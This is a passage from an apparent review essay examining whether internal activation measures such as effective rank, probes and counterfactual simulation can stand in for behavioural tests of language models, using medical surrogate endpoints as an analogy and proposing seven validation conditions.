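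The results changed abruptly during training. On the sums, OLMo 3 32B scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on ten common datasets remained stable throughout. The jumps also appeared in the probabilities of the answers, so they were not caused by scoring each answer as either right or wrong. A single further training step hardly changed the results, and averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the jumps but did not remove them.

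These checkpoints are a demanding but useful test of activation statistics because ordinary benchmarks cannot distinguish them. If rank shows how well a model generalises, it should differ between them.

Wen and colleagues tested seven measures: the effective rank and participation ratio of activations, and five based on gradients, which describe how the model's loss would change if its weights changed slightly. They computed each measure in every layer and correlated it across checkpoints with the probability of the correct answer. They kept the layers with the strongest positive and strongest negative correlations, and averaged the results over 14 datasets.

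The average correlations were between 0.35 and 0.56 in absolute value. That would be moderately encouraging if the layer had been fixed in advance, but with so many layers to choose from, some will correlate well by chance. A random measure reached about 0.4 when its layer was chosen the same way, so most of the apparent success could come from choosing the best layer.

The correlation can also change sign between layers. On one dataset, the effective rank of activations had a correlation of 0.65 with generalisation in one layer and −0.67 in another. A reader who did not already know which checkpoints generalised well could not tell whether to prefer high or low rank. Measuring only one layer does not solve this, because Wen and colleagues found checkpoints that generalised well, some with high rank and some with low rank, in the same layer.

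The averages hide some strong results. The best positive correlation for activation rank was 0.87 on one dataset and only 0.15 on another. A measure that worked on one known kind of task could still be useful if the correlation appeared at the same layer and with the same sign on new checkpoints.

A more basic reason why no single statistic works may be that one number per layer cannot measure several abilities that vary independently. Wen and colleagues found that a checkpoint which generalised well on one dataset often did badly on another. The correlation across checkpoints was only 0.43 even between two collections of film reviews, and it was close to zero between sentiment and topic classification.

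### Choosing a checkpoint by its behaviour

Wen and colleagues had more success using their simple tests directly. They picked two checkpoints of OLMo 3 32B, one from 4.5 trillion tokens into training that did consistently well on the tests and one from 4.9 trillion that did consistently badly. They then gave both the same further training.

| Test after further training | Checkpoint at 4.5 trillion tokens | Checkpoint at 4.9 trillion tokens |
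|---|---|---|
| GPQA, difficult science questions, after training on mathematics | 36.3% | 29.8% |
| Resistance to attacks that supply the start of a harmful answer | 53% | 21% |

The checkpoint with less training did better on both tests. It also did better than the final checkpoint of the main training run and a later one from the next stage of training, which a developer would normally have used. The tests therefore detected a difference that neither the amount of training nor the standard benchmarks indicated.

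Two checkpoints chosen for being far apart do not show how well the behavioural tests would rank a dozen ordinary ones. Wen and colleagues also did not give the same further training to checkpoints chosen by effective rank, so the two methods have not been compared directly. The behavioural tests still have a practical advantage, because a good score always means the same thing, whereas a high effective rank was a good sign in some layers and a bad one in others.

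The usual argument for activation measures, that they need no labels, is also weaker here. Wen and colleagues generated many of their questions from templates or simple rules, so they already had the correct answers. They scored most of the tests by comparing the probabilities of fixed answers, so nobody had to grade the output.

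## Predictions from tested mechanisms and trained readouts

Effective rank is hard to interpret because nobody has linked it to an outcome. The best evidence that a model's internals can indicate its quality comes from two approaches that link activations to outcomes. Researchers can train a readout, a small classifier that learns from labelled examples which activations accompany right and wrong answers. They can also find the part of the activity that produces right answers, confirm its role by changing it and observing the output, and then check whether it also operates on a new input.

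### Three approaches on the two-pixel network

The two-pixel network computes 2A − 2B + C and misreads 13 of the 110 daylight images. A summary statistic such as effective rank gives one number for the whole set of images, so it cannot identify those 13. The score C − 2B − 9A is positive on exactly the misread images, so a readout that computes it would detect every error. But training that readout requires examples of errors, and the network makes none on the 12 dusk images its developers collected. They could not have trained it until the network misread daylight images.

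Developers can use a tested mechanism to detect errors without first collecting examples of them. Suppose they have established that neurons A and B carry the comparison between the pixels. They can insert the values of A and B from a new image into a run on a dusk image, leaving C at its dusk value. For the image (9, 10), this gives 2·0 − 2·1 + 0.5 = −1.5, which means "right". The network's own answer was "left", so something other than the comparison must have decided it. This check flags all 13 errors and none of the 97 correct answers.

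The example is easier than a real case because we know what A, B and C compute. In a language model, most of the work is finding out what the parts compute.

### Locating a mechanism in a language model

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, applied this idea mainly to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model from 2024. One of their tasks is to find the name that appears only once in a text. In "Anna and Ben were working at the shop. Anna decided to give a book to", the answer is Ben. Earlier research suggested that models solve this by keeping track of whether the unrepeated name came first or second. To find where the model stores that position, the researchers used a method called Distributed Alignment Search:

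1. Run the model on a base text, such as the one about Anna and Ben, and on a source text in which the unrepeated name comes first.
2. At a chosen layer and token, replace part of the base activations with the same part of the source activations.
3. Adjust which part is replaced until the output is what the proposed mechanism predicts. Here the position changes from "second" to "first", so the model should now answer "Anna".

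In symbols, the new activations are

r_new = (I − QᵀQ) · r_base + QᵀQ · r_source

where I is the identity matrix and the rows of Q are directions of length 1 at right angles to each other. QᵀQ · r is the part of r that lies along those directions. Because the method searches for directions, it can work even if every neuron is polysemantic.

Huang and colleagues use a method they call counterfactual simulation to predict whether the model's answer to a new input is correct. They transplant the stored position from that input into many inputs that the model is known to answer correctly. If the model answered the new input with the first name, the transplants should make it answer the other inputs with the first name too. The score is the share of transplants that produce the expected answer.

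The score compares the transplants with the model's own answer, so it needs no label for the new input. But it should miss some errors for the same reason. If a model wrongly stores Lyon as a city in Italy, transplanting the stored country will consistently produce "Italy", and the wrong answer will get a high score.

### Predicting errors on changed inputs

The other four tasks were to judge whether a price falls within a range, name the country a city is in, answer MMLU exam questions, and obey an instruction not to reveal any knowledge of Harry Potter. Huang and colleagues then changed details that should not affect the solution, such as the currency symbol or the wording of the prompt.

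The table compares counterfactual simulation with two simpler methods, output confidence and a probe. Output confidence is the average log-probability the model gives the tokens of its answer. A probe is a trained readout, in this case a linear classifier fitted to activations labelled "correct" or "wrong". The table gives each method's AUROC, which is the probability that it ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The first figure in each pair is for familiar inputs and the second is for changed ones. Each figure for output confidence comes from the best of four settings.

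| Task and change | Output confidence | Probe at the last prompt token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, different currency symbol | 0.804 → 0.631 | 0.955 → 0.627 | 0.907 → 0.856 |
| MMLU, misleading extra option | 0.810 → 0.770 | 0.804 → 0.694 | 0.785 → 0.810 |
| Harry Potter, reworded prompt | 0.682 → 0.739 | 0.940 → 0.648 | 0.919 → 0.772 |

On familiar inputs, the probe did best on two of these tasks, but it lost most of its advantage when the inputs changed. When the researchers reworded the task with the names, the probe's score fell from 0.822 to 0.444, so it ranked wrong answers above right ones slightly more often than not. Training the probe at the mechanism's location helped more on some tasks than on others. This raised the score from 0.607 to 0.806 with Chinese names, but only from 0.627 to 0.693 with the new currency symbol.

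Counterfactual simulation was the best method on 8 of the 10 changed versions of the tasks, and its average score was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods. The researchers chose layers and other settings using familiar data before testing on the changed inputs, so the result is more convincing than the correlations for effective rank, which came from layers picked after testing.

The city task shows when the extra work is useful. The prompt contained two example cities from one country, and the researchers varied the country. With ordinary examples, the model was 90% accurate.

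| Country of the examples | Model's accuracy | Output confidence (AUROC) | Counterfactual simulation (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | 89% | 0.933 | 0.932 |
| India | 85% | 0.911 | 0.928 |
| Zimbabwe | 82% | 0.898 | 0.947 |
| Panama | 78% | 0.792 | 0.934 |
| Suriname | 72% | 0.739 | 0.931 |

While the model remained accurate, its confidence was just as informative and took much less compute. Confidence became a poor guide when accuracy fell, which is when a developer most needs a warning.

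These scores overstate how useful the predictors would be in practice, because half the answers in every test set were wrong. Suppose a predictor catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 20% of correct answers. If half the answers are wrong, 80% of the flagged answers are errors. But the model was still 91% accurate on prices with the new currency symbol, so 1,000 answers would contain 90 errors. The predictor would flag 72 of them along with 182 correct answers, so only 28% of the flagged answers would be errors.

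AUROC also measures only how the scores rank the answers. Halving every score leaves the ranking unchanged but lowers an average score of 90% to 45%. A developer who wanted to estimate a model's accuracy by averaging the scores would first have to check them against labelled answers from similar inputs.

The method also depends on researchers knowing how the model solves the task. For MMLU, which mixes subjects such as law and algebra, the known mechanism covers only how the model selects an answer option, and on familiar questions the method did slightly worse than plain confidence. Huang and colleagues argue that such partial knowledge can still help, and the result with the misleading extra option supports them, although the gain was small.

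### Robust and brittle reasoning

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposes a much harder test. Competitors must predict whether a model that has solved an olympiad problem will also solve altered versions of it, for example with different side lengths for a triangle. They may use the model's internal activity to make the prediction.

The organisers tried two methods on DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model. A probe on the activations at the last input token was right 58.37% of the time, and a classifier based on the model's uncertainty while it reasoned was right 69.23% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The results varied by 7.5 percentage points for the probe and 10.13 for the uncertainty method, and each is the best of several types of classifier, so the probe may be hardly better than guessing.

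These are starting points for a competition, and better methods may well do better. Counterfactual simulation would be difficult to apply because nobody has a verified description of how the model solves an olympiad problem. The organisers also have to generate altered problems and test the models on them to get the labels. If a problem already has such variants, a developer could test the model on them directly instead of using the predictor.

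### Predicting which models will generalise

So far the predictions have been about single answers. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, studied whole models that ordinary tests could not tell apart. They trained 270 tiny transformers, with at most about 153,000 parameters, to classify strings of parentheses. A model could succeed by learning either of two rules:

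- **Equal count:** the string has as many opening as closing parentheses.
- **Nesting:** in addition, no point in the string has more closing than opening parentheses before it or at it.

The string "(())" satisfies both rules, and "(()" satisfies neither. Every training example satisfied both or neither, so either rule gave perfect answers, and all 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy. The string "))((" satisfies only the equal-count rule, because its parentheses don't nest. The researchers tested the models on 1,000 such strings to see which rule each had learned.

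Li and colleagues then looked for signs of the nesting rule using only the familiar strings. Each attention head in a transformer gives every earlier token a weight. In some models, a head's weights at the end of the string separated the positions that broke the nesting condition from those that didn't. They counted a head as hierarchical if it did this on at least 80% of the strings that had both kinds of position.

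Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head followed the nesting rule on most of the new strings, but only 68% of the models that followed the rule this often had such a head. None of the one-layer models had a hierarchical head or learned the nesting rule.

Training settings were a possible confounder, as they were for effective rank, so Li and colleagues compared three ways to predict whether a held-out model would nest. The table gives the AUROC for each.

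| Predictor | Held-out models with familiar settings | Models with an unseen combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Readout trained on general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

A model's training settings were more useful than its internal measures when the settings were familiar. The settings were almost useless for an unseen combination, but the internal measures retained some value. This supports internal measures as indicators of model quality more strongly than the evidence for effective rank does. The readout did as well as the head, even though it used only general statistics, such as the largest attention weight, and no information about nesting.

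The evidence was weaker in a second experiment, in which 79 language models turned statements into questions. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a model that has learned the grammar moves "does" to the front, while one that has learned to move the first auxiliary verb produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" Of the 59 models with a head that attended to the main verb's auxiliary, 76% generalised correctly. Judging from the reported figures, about 67% of all 79 models did, so finding the head improved the prediction by only about 9 percentage points.

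### Signs that are not causes

Li and colleagues also tested whether the hierarchical heads caused the behavior they predicted. They forced every head to spread its attention evenly over all the earlier tokens, which removes any hierarchical pattern. As expected, this made models with one type of hierarchical head worse at applying the nesting rule to the new strings. But it made models with another type better at it, so those heads had been hindering use of the rule even though their presence predicted it. In the models that formed questions, removing the pattern made almost no difference.

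A pattern can therefore be a good sign of what a model has learned without helping to produce the behaviour. This doesn't really contradict Huang and colleagues' findings, because they compared answers from one model at a time, while Li and colleagues compared many models trained on one task. A pattern that tends to develop alongside a rule can distinguish models that learned the rule from models that didn't. But it is a riskier proxy than a cause, because a change in training could remove the pattern and leave the rule, or remove the rule and leave the pattern.

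Interventions can also mislead when they are tested only on familiar data. Spreading the heads' attention evenly lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, so someone who tested only those strings could have concluded that the heads hardly mattered. The effects on new strings were substantial, and their correlation with the effects on familiar strings was just 0.24. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) makes a related point about gender errors in machine translation. A component might respond to gender directly, or it might respond to professions as a stand-in for gender. Both explanations can survive repeated experiments, and only their different predictions for new data can show which is right.

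All these results come from tasks with two known rules and readily available strings that distinguish them. If a developer has such strings, running the model on them is a more reliable test than examining the head. The head would be most useful for a shift that the developer cannot reproduce, but that is also when it is hardest to know which head to look for.

### From one model to another

A predictor would be far more useful if it also worked on the next model. Trott (2025) distinguishes several ways mechanisms in two models can correspond in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*. The mechanisms may perform the same function, occupy similar positions, develop at similar times in training, connect to other components in similar ways, or have a similar geometry.

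Trott measured two of these for a very simple pattern, heads that attend to the previous token. The study used Pythia language models of four sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Each size had nine training runs that differed only in their random starting point and the order of the data. The heads appeared at almost the same time in every run, after about 1,000 training steps. Their position was less consistent, and in the smallest model they tended to form in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others.

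If even repeated runs of one small model differ in this way, a predictor that reads a fixed layer and head probably won't work after a new training run. The parentheses rule avoids this problem because it accepts any head that behaves in the right way, wherever it is. Huang and colleagues specify layers for each mechanism, such as layers 9 to 12 for the position of a name, so a new model would need a new search. Trott did not test whether the heads had the same function in each model, which matters because two types of head in the parentheses models both tracked nesting but had opposite effects.

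### Estimating accuracy from a few labels

Activations that predict errors only roughly can still help a tester decide which inputs to label. Suppose a model is 95% accurate on ordinary inputs, which make up 80% of the total, and 55% accurate on unusual ones. Its overall accuracy is 87%. Labelling 100 random inputs estimates this with a standard error of 3.4 percentage points. If the activations of an intermediate layer separate the two groups, the tester can instead label 80 random ordinary inputs and 20 random unusual ones. This reduces the standard error to 3.0 points, which would take about 129 labels if the inputs were drawn at random from the whole set.

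If the layer separates the inputs by something irrelevant, such as brightness, this procedure doesn't improve the estimate but does little harm. Methods that choose particular inputs, instead of sampling at random within each group, can make the estimate worse than random selection would if the layer is badly chosen. According to *LaF* (2022), one such method, CES, selects the inputs with the lowest cross-entropy relative to the whole test set, so that a small sample resembles the full set. But a sample can match the full set in one layer's activations and still contain too few difficult inputs. In the example, a sample with 10 unusual inputs instead of 20 would give an average estimate of 91%, and labelling more inputs in the same proportions would not correct it.

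The layer also matters when the aim is to find failures. In *Neuron Sensitivity Guided Test Case Selection for Deep Learning Testing* (2023), the fault detection rate for a classifier of small photographs differed by 24.6% between the first and last layers. But unless the tester corrects for how the inputs were chosen, tests chosen to find failures usually give a poor estimate of accuracy because they overrepresent errors.

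Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026), in *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, compared the two aims on 17 language models fine-tuned to classify program code, for example to detect security vulnerabilities. They combined seven features with 12 selection strategies and used simple random sampling as a baseline. Features based on internal representations, the family that includes surprise adequacy, were more robust for estimating accuracy, while features based on the model's uncertainty were better at finding failures early.

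This is fairly good evidence that internal activity can help testers learn more from a limited number of labels, at least for classification. But the results varied substantially between tasks and models, and Asgari and colleagues left out models that generate code. A tester with a new model would have to compare the chosen method with random sampling on that model, and the labels needed for this comparison would reduce the savings.

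## What a measure must satisfy before it can replace a test

A tester who uses activations to choose inputs still runs the test afterwards. But if a developer replaces the test with an activation measure, nothing later corrects a misleading value. Medical researchers have worked on the same problem for decades. A trial that waits to see which patients die can take years, so researchers often measure something quicker, such as blood pressure or tumour size. They call this measurement a surrogate endpoint and the outcome that matters to patients the true endpoint.

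### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

A surrogate has to support the right conclusion about a treatment, which is harder than correlating with the outcome. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, therefore required that a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate also be a valid test of whether it affects the true endpoint. His main criterion, simplified to one measurement per patient, is

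P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

where T is the true outcome, S the surrogate and Z the treatment. Once we know the surrogate, knowing the treatment must add nothing. For example, two patients with the same blood pressure must have the same risk of a heart attack, whichever drug they took. For neural networks, Z could be the training recipe. Two models with the same effective rank would then have to be equally accurate on average, whichever recipe produced them.

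*Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) describes a case in which doctors mistakenly relied on a good correlate. Patients with a certain kind of irregular heartbeat are almost four times as likely to die of heart problems. Three drugs suppressed these heartbeats, and more than 200,000 people a year in the United States eventually took them, although no trial had checked whether they reduced deaths. When researchers ran such a trial, 63 patients died on two of the drugs, compared with 26 on the matching placebos. Later results showed that the third drug also increased the risk of death.

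Fleming and DeMets think the usual reason for such failures is that a drug also affects the outcome in ways that bypass the surrogate. They report similar trouble with the CD4 count, a measure of immune cells, in 16 trials of HIV treatments. The count improved significantly in 7 of the 8 trials in which treatment delayed AIDS or death, but also in 6 of the 8 in which it did not. Someone who relied on the count would have judged the treatment correctly in 9 of the 16 trials, only slightly more often than by guessing.

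A measure that correlates perfectly with the outcome within each treatment group can still indicate that the worse treatment is better, as *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (2003) demonstrates with a simple graph. The same can happen with models. Suppose a model's percentage accuracy is exactly 1.5 times its rank under recipe A and equal to its rank under recipe B. If recipe A gives a rank of 50 and recipe B a rank of 60, the models are 75% and 60% accurate. Higher rank means higher accuracy within each recipe, yet choosing the recipe with the higher rank gives the worse model.

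### Is Prentice's criterion too strict?

Prentice called his own criterion "rather restrictive" and doubted that many surrogates would meet it. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls it a very high and probably unrealistic standard. The reporting guideline *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* describes it as important in concept but of limited practical use.

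Begg and Leung (2000) make a deeper objection in *On the Use of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Trials (with Discussion)*. They discuss a calculation in which predictors of mortality give nearly three times as much information about a treatment's effect on mortality as the deaths themselves. They accept the mathematics but think the strategy behind it is flawed, which they blame on the criterion.

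Meeting the criterion may also not be enough. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* points out that meeting it does not guarantee a causal link between a treatment's effects on the surrogate and on the outcome, partly because the surrogate and the outcome may share a common cause.

Buyse (2011), in *Statistical validation of surrogate outcome measures*, worries that Prentice's definition made people too pessimistic and describes a more practical approach based on two correlations. Across patients, the surrogate should correlate closely with the true outcome. Across trials, a treatment's effect on the surrogate should correlate closely with its effect on the outcome. Checking this usually requires data from many trials, which is a serious obstacle in medicine.

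A developer can test a measure much more easily on small neural networks, by training dozens of them, changing one setting at a time, and checking whether the changes that raise the measure also improve the target. Kulkarni and colleagues' 108 models come close to such a set of trials, and rank mostly failed this check.

The seven conditions below require a measure to lead to good decisions. They don't require it to capture the whole effect of a change, which Prentice's criterion does require.

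### Condition 1: a named target

"Quality" can mean low loss on ordinary text, accuracy after a distribution shift, resistance to attacks, or resistance to damage from compression. A measure may track one of these and miss the others. Unembedding rank, for example, was a better guide to damage from compression than to how well Kulkarni and colleagues' models learned Python. Stating which kind of quality a measure is meant to track stops people from using evidence about one kind to support claims about another.

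The definition of "how well a suite finds faults" has to be precise, because the phrase could mean the number of wrong answers or the number of distinct causes, and Aghababaeyan and colleagues got different results for the two.

### Condition 2: an association on the cases where it will be used

Prentice thought it impractical to look for a surrogate that works for every treatment. Blood pressure may be a good surrogate for heart disease when comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not when comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Even two treatments that affect the surrogate in the same way can have different effects on the disease. *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* notes that statins lower cholesterol and reduce heart attacks and similar events, while a hormone therapy that also lowers cholesterol increases them.

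Under this condition, validating an activation measure only on convenient cases is not enough. A correlation found on test suites full of crude adversarial images is weak evidence for a correlation on suites of ordinary photographs. Huang and colleagues trained probes on familiar inputs, and the probes lost much of their accuracy when details of the inputs changed.

How strong the association must be depends on how often the user can afford to be wrong. Take two models, and let x be the difference between them on the measure and y the difference on the target, both scaled to a variance of 1. The measure ranks the models correctly if x and y have the same sign. If the two quantities are jointly normal with correlation r, then

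y = r·x + √(1 − r²)·z

where z is normal, with variance 1, and independent of x. The point (x, z) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, so the chance of a correct ranking is the share of the circle in which x and y have the same sign. That share consists of two wedges, each with an angle of π/2 + arcsin(r). Dividing their sum by the full circle, 2π, gives

P(correct ranking) = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

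A measure with a correlation of 0.4 is right about 63% of the time, rising to 67% at 0.5 and 86% at 0.9. Being right 90% of the time requires a correlation of 0.95. Correlations of 0.4, which Chen and colleagues counted as moderate, are therefore well below what a replacement for testing needs.

### Condition 3: an association that survives control for confounders

A confounder can reverse the apparent direction of a relation. Suppose a developer trains six models, three with small batches and three with large ones:

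| Batch size | Effective rank (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 40 | 50 |
| Small | 50 | 49 |
| Small | 60 | 48 |
| Large | 70 | 60 |
| Large | 80 | 59 |
| Large | 90 | 58 |

The linear correlation between rank and accuracy is 0.79 across all six models but −1 within each batch size. The positive correlation arises only because large batches raised both rank and accuracy. A developer who picked the large-batch model with the highest rank would get the least accurate of the three.

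Rank orders 9 of the 15 pairs correctly, or 60%. The formula above would give 79% for a correlation of 0.79, but it assumes a joint normal distribution, and these models form two clusters. All 9 correct pairs compare a small-batch model with a large-batch one, so the developer could have ordered those pairs by batch size alone.

The example also fails Prentice's criterion. If we extend the straight line through each group, a large-batch model is 13 points more accurate than a small-batch model of the same rank.

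Model size, training length and training settings are the usual confounders in comparisons between models. When comparing test suites, the first confounder to control is the number of tests. The relation between neuron coverage and faults became weak and inconsistent once researchers held that number fixed.

### Condition 4: information beyond a cheap baseline

Developers usually know a model's loss, its training settings and its confidence in each answer before they compute any activation measure. A measure that only repeats this information adds work and complexity without improving any decision.

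Suppose a measure has a correlation of 0.5 with accuracy on new data, loss on ordinary data has a correlation of −0.8 with it, and the measure has a correlation of −0.625 with loss. The correlation that remains after controlling for loss is

(0.5 − (−0.625)·(−0.8)) / √((1 − 0.625²)·(1 − 0.8²)) = 0

The measure looks moderately useful alone but adds nothing for someone who knows the loss, at least if the relations are linear.

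The comparison also has to include the cases where the measure is supposed to help. Testing Huang and colleagues' method only on familiar inputs would not have shown its main advantage over output confidence.

### Condition 5: a layer and threshold fixed in advance

A researcher who tries many layers and reports the best one will often find a sizeable correlation in pure noise. Take 20 models and a measure unrelated to their quality. In any one layer, the correlation will be stronger than 0.44 in one direction or the other about 5% of the time. In a network with 32 layers, if the layers were independent, the chance that at least one of them passed that mark would be

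1 − 0.95³² = 81%

In half of such searches, the strongest correlation would exceed about 0.51. A measure with that correlation would appear to rank two models correctly 67% of the time, but it would be right only 50% of the time.

Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so a search across 32 layers has fewer than 32 independent chances of a false positive. If the layers were equivalent to only 8 independent ones, the probability of at least one false positive would fall to 34%, which is still far too high. Trying several thresholds, sets of prompts or summary statistics multiplies the chances again.

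A researcher can guard against chance correlations by choosing the layer and threshold on one group of models, recording them with the expected sign of the correlation, and then computing the correlation on different models. A correlation found by chance will average zero on the new models. Wen and colleagues' random measure showed that chance correlations are a practical concern.

### Condition 6: improvement when someone raises the measure on purpose

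A developer who uses a measure to make decisions will eventually try to raise it. Fleming and DeMets use a trial of fluoride in 202 women with osteoporosis to show how this can go wrong. The treatment raised bone density in the lower spine by 35%, but the women who took it had more fractures than those on placebo, 163 compared with 136 in the spine and 72 compared with 24 elsewhere. The trial's researchers concluded that fluoride had made the bones denser but more brittle.

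Most activation measures can be manipulated. Rescaling neurons can change coverage or effective rank without changing any of the model's answers, so training that rewards a high value may raise the measure by rescaling neurons rather than improving the model. When Harel-Canada and colleagues rewarded attacks for raising coverage, the attacks succeeded less often.

Picking the model with the highest value out of many candidates is a milder way of raising a measure. If a measure's correlation with quality is 0.5, the top model out of 100 will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean on the measure but only about 1.25 above it in quality. This is still better than choosing at random, but the measure makes the chosen model look much better than it is.

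### Condition 7: a better decision

A measure could meet the first six conditions and still be useless because the association is too weak to change many decisions or computing the measure uses more resources than it saves. The only way to find out is to make the decision both with and without the measure and compare the results.

Wen and colleagues came close to this when they chose a checkpoint by its behaviour. When they sampled more checkpoints around it, the chosen one still generalised best after further training.

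### Routing questions in African languages

Ogunade (2026), in *Structure, Association, and Decision Value*, applied a decision test of this kind to activation statistics. The decision, called routing, was whether to pass a question from a small language model to a larger one. Each question asked whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The test set had 600 questions in each of 15 African languages.

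The small model had about 118 million parameters and answered 41.0% of the questions correctly. The larger model had about 278 million, needed roughly eight times as much computation, and answered 54.5% correctly. Guessing would score 33.3%, so both were weak at the task. They were also far less capable than the leading models of 2026.

Ogunade computed effective rank from the activations for each text's tokens and correlated it with the benefit of using the larger model. Language was a confounder that could hide or create a correlation. With all languages pooled, the correlation for effective rank was −0.009. Within languages, it was −0.127, so texts with a higher effective rank tended to benefit slightly less. For another statistic, which measures how far the token vectors point in different directions, the correlation fell from 0.296 with languages pooled to 0.061 within languages.

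The correlation of −0.127 is almost certainly not due to chance, since its p-value was about 6 × 10⁻³² after correction for the 27 combinations of model, layer and statistic tried. But with 9,000 questions, even a very weak correlation can produce a tiny p-value. Under the formula above, a measure with a correlation of this size puts two questions in the right order only about 54% of the time.

The result also depended on how Ogunade defined the benefit. One definition was the increase in the probability given to the right answer. The other scored the larger model +1 for correcting a wrong answer, −1 for replacing a right one with a wrong one, and 0 for doing neither.

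| Signal | Correlation with increase in probability | Correlation with corrected or spoiled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | −0.127 | −0.027 (not significant) |
| Small model's confidence | 0.003 | −0.099 |

A routing system's accuracy depends on which answers the larger model corrects and which it spoils, and effective rank was nearly useless for predicting either. Ogunade at first trained the router to predict the increase in probability but scored it on correct answers. Fixing this mismatch raised the router's accuracy from 52.4% to 53.5% when 60% of the questions went to the larger model.

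The next table gives accuracy on the 11 languages where the small model did better than chance. "Activation statistics" refers to the corrected router, which used effective rank and the other statistics.

| Share of questions sent to the larger model | Random choice | Confidence | Activation statistics | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 45.7% | 46.6% | 46.8% | 47.2% |
| 40% | 48.6% | 50.6% | 50.4% | 50.8% |
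| 60% | 51.9% | 54.3% | 53.5% | 54.5% |
| 80% | 54.8% | 56.4% | 55.9% | 56.5% |

Sending every question to the larger model gave 57.7%, better than any of these. A perfect router would have reached 68.8% while sending no more than 40% of the questions to the larger model, because it would have left the small model the questions that only it answered correctly. Routing with these signals achieved very little of that large possible gain.

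Ogunade concludes that routing was not worthwhile with these signals. That is slightly too harsh for someone who can run the larger model on only 60% of questions, since choosing those questions by confidence and activation statistics together was 2.6 points better than choosing them at random. But confidence alone gave almost the same gain, and the activation statistics added 0.2 points, much less than the variation between languages.

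The effective rank whose correlation was −0.127 also came from mDeBERTa-base, the larger model in the routing experiment. A system that relied on this measure would have to run most of the larger model's computation before deciding whether to use that model.

The study covers only one task and one pair of models, and Ogunade added the comparison of the two definitions after noticing the mismatch. The results can't show that activation statistics never help with routing, but they do show that an extremely small p-value can have little practical value.

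### Uses that need fewer conditions

A weak correlate can still be useful if a real test follows. Fleming and DeMets recommend surrogates for early trials, where researchers only decide whether a treatment is promising enough for a large trial that measures the true outcome. A misleading surrogate can still do harm at this stage, for example by causing researchers to abandon a good treatment, but a dangerous drug would still have to go through the large trial before reaching the market.

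Suppose 20 of 1,000 checkpoints have a serious defect, and an activation measure flags 14 of them along with 98 sound ones. Only one in eight flagged checkpoints is defective, so the measure would be a poor replacement for testing. But a developer who tests the 112 flagged checkpoints finds 14 defective ones, whereas testing 112 chosen at random would find about 2.

A tester who uses a measure to choose which inputs to label must specify the goal, because the best inputs for estimating accuracy differ from the best ones for finding failures. The method must also have some advantage over random sampling. The measure does not have to remain predictive after controlling for confounders. If brightness explains why a layer separates easy inputs from hard ones, the separation still helps as long as it holds for the inputs at hand. Raising the measure does not have to improve anything either. The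 tester can choose any layer, provided they choose it before labeling and sample randomly within each group.

A measure has to meet even fewer conditions to be useful for diagnosing a training run. A sudden fall in effective rank can prompt a developer to run an evaluation even if nobody knows whether low rank causes harm. The measure doesn't have to relate to quality in the same way across models, or have a causal role, but the developer must compute it the same way every time. Kulkarni and colleagues recommend geometric measures for this purpose, and advise comparing them only between models with matched training settings and only alongside tests on actual tasks.

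Generating test inputs also tolerates an imperfect measure, because the model's answers show whether an input has exposed a fault. Kim and colleagues accept Neural Coverage (NLC) as a guide for generating inputs, although they reject it as a coverage measure. The measure must still meet condition 6, because the generator deliberately raises it, and the generator should find more faults per hour than a search without the measure.

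### How the measures do so far

The table shows whether measures from the earlier sections meet conditions 2 to 7 for replacing a test. The second column gives the target, which covers condition 1. "Met" means the condition held in at least one direct test, and "failed" means the expected result was absent or inconsistent. "Untested" includes cases where the evidence doesn't isolate the condition.

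| Measure | Target | 2: relevant cases | 3: confounders | 4: beyond baseline | 5: fixed in advance | 6: raised on purpose | 7: better decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | Faults a suite exposes | failed | failed | untested | failed | failed | failed |
| NLC | Faults a suite exposes | untested | untested | untested | met | met | untested |
| Effective rank of a model's activations | Loss or generalisation | failed | failed | failed | failed | untested | untested |
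| Effective rank of one text's activations | Answers a larger model corrects | failed | failed | failed | met | untested | failed |
| Representation dispersion | Which of several models is better | failed | untested | untested | met | met | untested |
| Probe for wrong answers | Whether an answer is right | failed | untested | failed | met | untested | untested |
| Counterfactual simulation | Whether an answer is right | met | untested | met | met | untested | untested |

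Several of these marks are based on weak evidence. NLC and dispersion each meet condition 6 based on a single study, and neuron coverage fails condition 7 based on a retraining experiment that might have missed a small benefit.

Counterfactual simulation has the best record, but it applies to the fewest cases because researchers must first find out how the model solves the task. Researchers don't yet know how useful it is for real decisions, such as choosing which answers a person should check.
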